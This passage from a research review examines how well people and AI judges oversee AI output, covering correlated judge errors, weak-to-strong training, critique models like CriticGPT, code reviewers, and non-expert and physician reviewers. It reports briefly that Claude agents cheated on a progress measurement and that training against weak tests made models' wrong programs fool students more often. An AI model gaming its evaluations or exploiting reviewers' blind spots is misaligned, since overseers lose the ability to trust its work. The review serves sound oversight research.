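*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It also showed that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

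Newer models still share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three judges, the result is about 1.4, so their unanimous agreement is only slightly better evidence than one model's opinion.

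Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate panel tested. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting method. In a specialist field, experts would probably have to provide those examples.

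*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A Colombian lawyer could often have picked out the right answer when only a minority of models gave it, but a majority vote could not.

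Discussion among models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of one model and instructed some copies to hold a true belief about a topic and others a false one. In panels of three, a copy that was alone in holding the true belief gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the false belief. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

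### Learning from a weak teacher's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model is trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and has to learn something better from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the gap between its weak teacher and a version trained on correct labels, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged confident predictions. Results were poor for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to real oversight. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, and *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that students tend to inherit a teacher's systematic errors. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Automated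 Alignment Researchers*, two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models in seven days, and a team of Claude agents then reached 97%. The agents could measure their progress because the correct answers were available, and they sometimes cheated on the measurement in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. For now, researchers still need good labels to find out whether the approach has worked.

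### How model judges differ from people

Carro and colleagues gave models the kind of debates about little-known science that had helped people, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The leading models probably did well before the debates because their training data included the facts, so the debates added little information.

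Even small models are trained on medical, legal and programming textbooks that most people never read. They are limited more by how well they use this material than by a lack of exposure to it, which makes them poor substitutes for laypeople. A model may recognise a technical term and roughly infer what follows from it, while a layperson has to rely on the debaters' explanation. Experiments with model judges could therefore underestimate how much expertise a human judge needs.

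Models also lack some human weaknesses. Kenton's judge assessed each solution eight times without getting tired or bored, whereas a tired person might start approving long proofs too readily. But people have beliefs and loyalties that are hard to reproduce in a model. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. However, the instructions told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its answer if it met strong arguments, so it may have kept giving wrong answers because it was following the first instruction.

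In other respects, people may be harder to fool. Writing in a solution that the judge is convinced would probably not deceive a person for long, and someone who had seen the trick a few times would start looking for it. Kenton's judge could not learn from experience. People might still fall for other tricks, such as flattery or false claims of expertise, that these mathematics experiments were not designed to detect. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues wrote that a key uncertainty is whether people will follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI, and they suggested studies with human judges.

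## Critique models that point out errors to human reviewers

Critique models have helped people notice errors in summaries and code that they would otherwise have missed. But most of these people already understood the material, and in the two experiments that measured time, reviewers took about as long with critiques as without them.

### When checking is easier than finding

Critique models are useful if checking a reported error takes less effort or knowledge than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, OpenAI's critique model for code. A program should open files only if they are in the folder "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's full path begins with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a name that starts the same way would pass the check. Finding this flaw takes some experience of computer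 security, but a reviewer can confirm it in a minute by creating a folder called "/safedir-private" and seeing whether the program opens a file in it. A reported crash is similarly easy to check, because the reviewer can repeat the steps and see whether the program fails.

Another example is harder to check. CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program included warnings that the program used a library that could be confused with an outdated, insecure one, and that it never verified whether a message had been altered. At least one of the comments was wrong. Running the program normally wouldn't reveal which, so the reviewer has to know something about the library or encryption.

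Clinical and legal judgements often can't be tested. A layperson can confirm from the medical record that a patient has fallen several times, but can't tell whether the falls make a blood thinner too dangerous. Nobody can test a contract clause to see whether a court would enforce it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues acknowledged that some questions never reduce to easier ones. For example, judging a plan to deal with climate change may raise difficult economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. They also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

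### Early critics for summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned a video game. Anyone who reads to the story's last line can confirm this, because it names the king as "Minecraft Steve".

In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could find. Those who saw eight critiques written by a model listed about 50% more. They might have been accepting plausible complaints, so the researchers also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers,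 so the longer lists were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

The labellers took no less time with help. They could have done the job without it by reading carefully, since each text took them ten minutes at most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can make up for limited attention, but not that it can make up for missing knowledge. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

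A model may also detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question. They then chose the better answer either by the model's own rating of how likely each was to contain a flaw, or by people's judgement of how serious the flaws described in its critiques were. For summaries, choosing by the model's ratings gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Choosing by critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

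For summaries, the model may have detected flaws that it didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that it may have recognised the style of labellers who tended to write weaker summaries. Either way, a rating without an explanation is of limited use to non-experts. It gives them reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check, so they have to search the whole answer themselves or pass it to someone who can.

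### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 and trained it with human feedback. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

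Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of ordinary code, they often disagreed about which was better, partly because nobody had established what was wrong with the code. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. A version of CriticGPT trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. Inventing a bug is easier than finding an unknown one, but making it subtle and realistic still takes a programmer.

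McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code containing naturally occurring errors that an earlier reviewer had caught. Contractors preferred its critiques to those written by other contractors in 63% of comparisons. They preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been inserted deliberately, like most of those it had trained on.

CriticGPT also reported more trivial problems and more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced versions about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than in critiques people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly removed false alarms while CriticGPT did most of the searching for bugs.

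The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique. They sometimes didn't know something a task required, such as a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues rank this as the second most important reason people found fewer bugs than the model, after the shortness of their reviews. CriticGPT could therefore fill gaps in an experienced programmer's knowledge. The study doesn't show whether people who can't program could have used it, because none took part.

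OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers. Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged. Flagging answers for a second look is useful because people can't recheck everything, but about three-quarters of the flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

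Critiques did not significantly improve reviewers' choices in an experiment on the hardest problems, because the critique models couldn't find the bugs either. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult competition problem, without running the code. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer. It added that CriticGPT dealt with errors that could be pointed out in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across many parts of an answer.

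### A code reviewer in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer on every pull request in the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex programming system, could read a project's whole codebase and run code. Giving the underlying model these abilities helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

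OpenAI had to balance its code reviewer's precision, the share of its comments that are correct, against its recall, the share of real errors that it reports. If a program has ten bugs and a reviewer makes eight comments, six of which identify different bugs, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Instructing the reviewer to report everything suspicious would raise recall but produce more false alarms. OpenAI put precision first because it expected developers to ignore or switch off a reviewer that wasted their time.

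The team wanted comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that a comment is right and that it is wrong. C(saved) is the damage avoided by fixing the problem, and C(verification) is the cost of having a person check the comment. C(false alarm) is the harm a wrong comment does, for example when a developer changes code that was already correct.

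Suppose a bug would cause ten hours of work, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another two. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the developer doesn't know that part of the program and needs five hours to check, the chance has to be above 58%. Fewer of the critic's comments are therefore useful to a less knowledgeable reviewer, even when the critic is equally accurate.

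Checking can be slow even for specialists. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz described comments that seemed wrong at first and proved right only after an hour of close study. The very experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the AI reviewer still found it hard to judge comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. They lacked knowledge of the particular project, which general programming experience does not provide.

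The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These rates show that developers found many of the comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. They also don't cover bugs in the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comments.

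Trębacz and colleagues also tested what share of known bugs the reviewer could find with different amounts of computing power. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computing power. One possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed Codex's code, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The team also suggested that the model could learn to write code that its own review would not catch. They saw no sign that this was seriously weakening oversight, but the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

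The OpenAI team considered over-reliance a serious risk because teams might treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI monitors how many problems still get through and did not consider the effect large then. It also reported that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later, but gave no figures.

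### How much newer reviewers catch

AI reviewers improved quickly in 2026. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, found 47.7% of the bugs in its five most important comments. Claude Opus 5, released in July, found 71.9% and cost about $3 per change on average.

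Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was accepted. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so people and Opus 5 together would have found 82.1% of all the bugs. This suggests that AI review can catch many errors that experienced people overlook, but that without human reviewers, about one in five of the bugs they caught would get through.

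Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes, from two large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to look elsewhere in the code, know how the project worked, or run the program. The smaller share of visible bugs accounted for about a fifth of the fall.

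Bugs that survive testing are harder still to catch. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang's *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. The most successful model, Opus 5.5 at its high-effort setting, accepted 45% of the wrong changes. False alarms were less common, with the three models rejecting correct changes in about 9% of reviews across all settings.

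The 45% figure may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. After collecting the results, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 cases and changed 11 of the labels, mostly because a test had checked for a detail that nobody had asked for. They had to decide what each request meant before they could measure the reviewers' accuracy.

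In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the replacement code suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of that suggested by human reviewers. The 16.6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counted any change made in response to a comment, while Zhong, Noei and colleagues looked for changes that resembled the suggested code.

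The researchers also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the code differently, so the AI may have identified a real problem but suggested the wrong fix.

### What the human reviewer still contributes

Part of a reviewer's job is now to decide which of the critic's comments matter. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments. CriticGPT's contractors did the same filtering, which requires technical knowledge whenever a false alarm sounds plausible. Reviewers also have to judge how much a problem matters in context, since an unhelpful error message that is trivial in a researcher's private script may be serious in a hospital's booking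 system.

People also know what the code is meant to do. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which every AI reviewer approved a faulty condition because a note in the code and the author's description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. A person who knows the purpose of a change can compare the program with that purpose instead of with the author's account of it. Sometimes this knowledge comes from a program's users and requires no programming skill. A payroll clerk may know that staff who leave mid-month should receive part of that month's salary, even if neither the code nor its description mentions them.

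In the study by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were questions meant to understand the code or the reasons for it, while more than 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. Human reviewers also passed on knowledge of the project, such as which components had been renamed, and developers adopted about three-quarters of these suggestions.

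Finally, people can catch problems the critic misses. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviews of 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's, which included only 10% of the points people had made. ChatGPT also made many other points, about 40% of which were meaningful. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at spotting severe bugs.

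Combining the two may work less well than these differences suggest, because a critic's comments affect where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review short programs containing planted problems. Each developer was meant to review one program alone, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that correctly listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI had written. When developers started from ChatGPT's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and focused mostly on the places it mentioned. They reported a larger number of minor problems than when they worked alone, but not a larger number of severe ones.

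The 82.1% that Yang and colleagues calculated for people and AI together depends on people continuing to find the bugs they find now. If they concentrate on the AI's comments instead, the real figure could be lower. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up!*, 46% were often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Having people review the code before they see the AI's comments might prevent this, but they would have to do a full review and check the comments as well.

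Even a complete and correct review saved developers no time in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The programs were only 75 to 528 lines long and required no specialist knowledge, so a critic might save more time in a large system where finding the relevant code takes hours. Yang and colleagues would let AI review code alone only when the changes are small and have minor consequences, and want a person to make the final decision on the rest.

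## Non-experts reviewing AI-written code and data analysis

Most of the reviewers in those studies could read the code. Many people who now get programs and data analyses from AI cannot, so they judge the work by its results or by a plain-language description. In experiments, such people noticed some mistakes but missed many others, including some that took no technical knowledge to see. It also matters whether they realise how much they miss, because a reviewer who is unsure can ask an expert.

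### Marketing staff checking an AI's analysis

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree, used marketing data at least monthly and had never worked as programmers or data scientists. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary TV company.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected any description that did not match the code. Participants saw only the descriptions and could not have found programming errors, so the test excluded them. Instead, participants looked for flaws in the approach, such as an unsuitable method or a missing step.

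Virk and Liu tried hard to make participants suspicious of the AI's work. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some that the researchers considered safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to an unsound decision. In one task, the AI had to find the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but it searched only within the range that the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had.

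The participants found real flaws, and nearly three-quarters of the 79 they identified involved technical content. Other complaints were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

The study has no comparison group of data scientists, so it cannot show how many more flaws experts would have found. Professionals also miss errors in their own fields. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study did not measure how often people would reject a sound one.

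### Why omissions were harder to see

In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, so it could not have found that another price, such as $900, would bring in more sales. A reader could spot this without knowing statistics by comparing the range in the question with the single price in the answer. Five of the ten participants noticed the problem.

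Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions when they appeared within paragraphs, or couldn't imagine what else it might have done. In a second survey, 18 similar professionals read new versions laid out in clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when they saw only the steps, but four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives.

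The step-by-step result is promising, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as eight of nine versus five of ten about one time in seven. The pricing flaw was also the only one that the new layout by itself made much easier to find.

Participants in the first survey were better at noticing errors than omissions. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the time of year, most participants did not point this out, although marketers know that holidays affect sales. In another task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, and nobody named one that it had left out. The researchers had thought of one, the delayed effect of marketing, since an advert may bring in customers weeks later.

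Reviewers can catch an explicit error by questioning what the AI wrote, but to notice an omission, they have to set the AI's account aside and work out what they would have included themselves. A clear layout doesn't help much, because it shows only the steps the AI took. Virk and Liu think the main difficulty was applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, a marketer may know a lot about holiday sales but not see where holidays belong in a statistical model.

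The alternatives were supposed to help reviewers imagine other choices, but most were as technical as the originals. In one task, they left the reviewer with three technical decisions to judge instead of one. The AI had compared two forecasting models by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. The better model scored about 134 million, a number that means little to most readers. One alternative was R², the percentage of the variation in sales that a model explains. Suggesting R² pointed to the problem, but a reader had to understand both measures to see why.

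People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks. These flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which may simply have encouraged people to think harder. Neither professional experience nor time spent explained why only some participants used the alternatives well. An employer who wanted good reviewers would therefore probably have to test candidates, as the researchers did in one of the story debates, and not just pick the most senior.

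### Low accuracy and overconfidence

Virk and Liu measured how many flaws people found, but not how sure people were of their verdicts. Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy justifies, so people can often be wrong without being overconfident. The clearest sign of overconfidence is confidence that does not fall when accuracy does. Measuring overconfidence requires a confidence rating for each judgement and an independent record of which judgements were right.

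Suppose a reviewer is right about 90% of simple programs but only 50% of complex ones. If their confidence matches their accuracy, an expert can take over the complex programs, but if they report 90% confidence in both, their confidence doesn't show which verdicts need rechecking. Experienced programmers can have this problem too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), they accurately judged 74% of correct statements about code but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both.

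*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 survey accounts from researchers who write code for their work, most of them from US universities. The survey measured confidence but not accuracy. Each respondent described one recent task and how they had checked the AI's output. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task alone, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

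Researchers with more programming experience were more confident in doing the task alone, but confidence in the AI was about the same at every level of experience. Only those with less than about 3.7 years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves.

Nobody checked whether the code was right, so this doesn't show that beginners trust AI too much. A beginner who expects the AI to write better code than they could may be correct. Beginners may also use AI to attempt work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers may use it to save time on tasks they can already do. People seldom have a recent example of using a tool they distrust, which may be why confidence in the AI varied so little with experience.

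The survey is more informative about how people decide that code is good enough. About 53% of the usable accounts mentioned running the code, and 19% mentioned reading it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a check by another person. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

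O'Brien and colleagues note that respondents may have done checks they didn't mention. But if the pattern is real, a supervisor can't infer from a researcher's confidence how carefully they checked the code. The accounts date from the summer of 2025, when most respondents were not yet using agents that run and repair their own code. These agents do some of the testing, but they also produce much more code that nobody has read.

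Experienced programmers may still be influenced by how code looks. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a problem and then gave them an AI's solution to draw on. Participants used more of the solution when it included comments, the notes that explain what code does, and their expertise made no significant difference. The experiment measured how much of the code people adopted, so it does not show whether the comments led them to make worse choices.

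### Insecure code that appears to work

Computer security is an especially hard test for non-experts because insecure programs usually do what their users want. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students, who could program but did not have to know anything about security. All 47 could search the web, but only 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex.

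The 33 people with the assistant wrote less secure code than the 14 without it on four of the five tasks. Only one of the 33 wrote a fully secure program for signing a message, compared with three of the 14. Twelve of the 33 wrote database code that an attacker could exploit by entering commands in place of a student's name, compared with one of the 14.

Another task was the "/safedir" problem from the CriticGPT example. The assistant often made the same mistake of checking only how the path began. People who wrote secure solutions either already knew that this check wasn't enough or found out online, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less.

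In this experiment, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than people without it did, on every task. On the encryption task, participants who had written insecure code rated their belief that it was secure at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the second average comes from only two people. Across all the tasks, the assistant's effect on the actual security of the answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

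Later results are mixed. According to *HiLDe* (2025), related studies confirm that programmers often write less secure code with AI. But *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two trials with more favourable results. In one, with 58 students, an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. In the other, with 25 people, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved security on more complex problems.

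In their own trial, 44 professional Java developers each completed one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to connect securely to a server. A server proves its identity with a digital certificate, and a common mistake is to write code that accepts any certificate, which lets an impostor intercept the connection. The program still connects, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem.

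Copilot helped the developers write code that worked but did not significantly improve its security. None of them produced a fully secure solution, with or without it. Many still thought their code was secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to how they rated it. Perry and colleagues' results suggest that AI makes people overconfident, but these developers were overconfident even without it.

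Mousavi and colleagues told the developers that security would count, but only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. When the researchers later wrote requests aimed at particular security problems, Copilot avoided some of the mistakes. An assistant may therefore supply part of the security knowledge a user lacks, but the user has to know enough to ask for it.

A trial of people repairing security flaws is also planned. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) expect AI to produce more repairs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden security tests. Their pilot with eight doctoral students found the opposite, with no such repairs among 16 attempts with AI and two among 16 without it, but it was too small to be conclusive. The full trial will offer 60 freelance developers a choice of small, free models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so, like the Copilot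 trial, it won't show how well people do with the most capable models.

More recent evidence suggests that AI-written code still has many security flaws for reviewers to find. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a benchmark in which automated attacks succeeded against about half of the AI-written programs that worked correctly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly available applications that people had built largely by telling an AI what they wanted, and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. There is no comparison figure for hand-written applications, but the result suggests that many of these developers released their work without noticing the problems.

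### Training against reviewers who make mistakes

A model can also learn which mistakes its reviewers miss. The non-programmers in New York University's code-debate pilots did well partly because the dishonest models lied clumsily, and training against reviewers could make the lies more convincing. Wen and colleagues' experiment with student programmers is the main attempt to measure this effect on people.

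The researchers trained the model with an automatic reward instead of human judgments. To imitate the students' simple tests, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. The students approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training.

The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests. In one case, a student's tests made the worse program look better. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the first one but passed 58.3% of the full set.

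When the researchers instead rewarded a model for passing the full set of tests, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy well but overconfidence only roughly. Most of the additional mistaken approvals came from students who said they were 75% rather than 100% confident. The payment scheme discouraged students from answering 50%, so the researchers warn against reading these ratings as true probabilities. In the parallel task about stories, reviewers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence.

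The faults that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found also affect the programming result. The training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. That limit may have led the model to write dense code, so the students' difficulty in reading it might not result from training against weak tests.

In the story task, the reward model judged arguments without seeing the story, so it could reward them only for sounding plausible. Wen's team defended this as realistic because human reviewers often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues replied that judges in the earlier story debates had other ways to assess an argument, such as verified quotations.

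Since then, the clearest evidence that training exploits a weak reviewer comes from the mathematics experiment in which a smaller Gemini model was the judge. That experiment supports the mechanism Wen and colleagues proposed, but it can't show how many wrong answers a person would have accepted.

### Ways of showing the work that helped

Participants in Virk and Liu's surveys often asked for charts and concrete results instead of statistical measures. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Some of this would be easy to provide. For example, the square root of the forecasting model's error score gives a typical error of about 11,600, in the same units as sales. A manager could compare that with an ordinary week's sales to decide whether the forecast was useful.

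Revealing examples can also help, as when tiny databases let non-programmers choose between Codex's queries. Virk and Liu's participants had to think of such examples themselves, working from a description of methods they had never used.

Other tools make the intermediate steps visible. Virk and Liu cite research in which people diagnosed errors better when software broke AI-written spreadsheet code into helper columns or showed a robot's program as a diagram. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes a system that translates code back into a plain phrase so users can see what it is about to do. It also cites an experiment in which continuously displaying the values inside a running program made AI-written code easier to check. The participants could read code, though, and someone who can't may not know what the values should be.

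Some of the researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had made their own test data. One created two small files with an obvious right answer and ran the AI's code on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI tools could offer such data automatically. They also recommend comparing the output with something independent of the AI, such as a hand calculation or an earlier result. Asking the same AI to explain its code isn't an independent check. The user still has to know what comparison would be suitable, which may take an expert in a specialist subject.

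Checking a program by its output works best when every important error would be visible there. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants mainly judged programs this way, but it was not always enough. Over half at some point got code from Copilot that produced no output, and people with little programming experience found the amount of code intimidating. Even a finished chart can mislead, because anyone can see whether its bars are the right colour but not whether the program left out a third of the customers before drawing them.

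## How well experts themselves catch AI errors

Experiments in medicine and teaching suggest that having experts check the AI's work only partly makes up for the many errors non-experts miss. Training protects people from some bad advice that misleads beginners, but experts still miss many errors, and a faulty AI can make them less accurate than they would have been alone.

### Physicians and a failing diagnostic AI

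*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI stops working. Each of 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommending an answer for each. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

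The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, so they rejected some of its wrong answers, but they were less accurate than physicians judging the same recordings without the AI.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not improve their final answers, though the researchers had expected it to keep them thinking for themselves. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the recommendation first. The first group's initial answers had stayed about as accurate as before, but their final answers got worse because they gave up correct answers to agree with the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers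 also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Yet the last block had an additional clue, since the sound and the image on the screen came from different recordings.

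Only 11 of these physicians were fully experienced. Another 19 were doctors in supervised training, and 18 were final-year medical students. Experience made no significant difference to the results, though 11 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The physicians also had no patient to examine. On the other hand, a real AI would probably fail less completely than this one, which could make the failure harder to notice.

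Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor AI statistically, for instance by tracking how often it reports a problem. That check would have missed this failure, because the AI called the correct number of the last ten recordings abnormal (five) but picked the wrong ones.

### Errors planted in ratings of teaching videos

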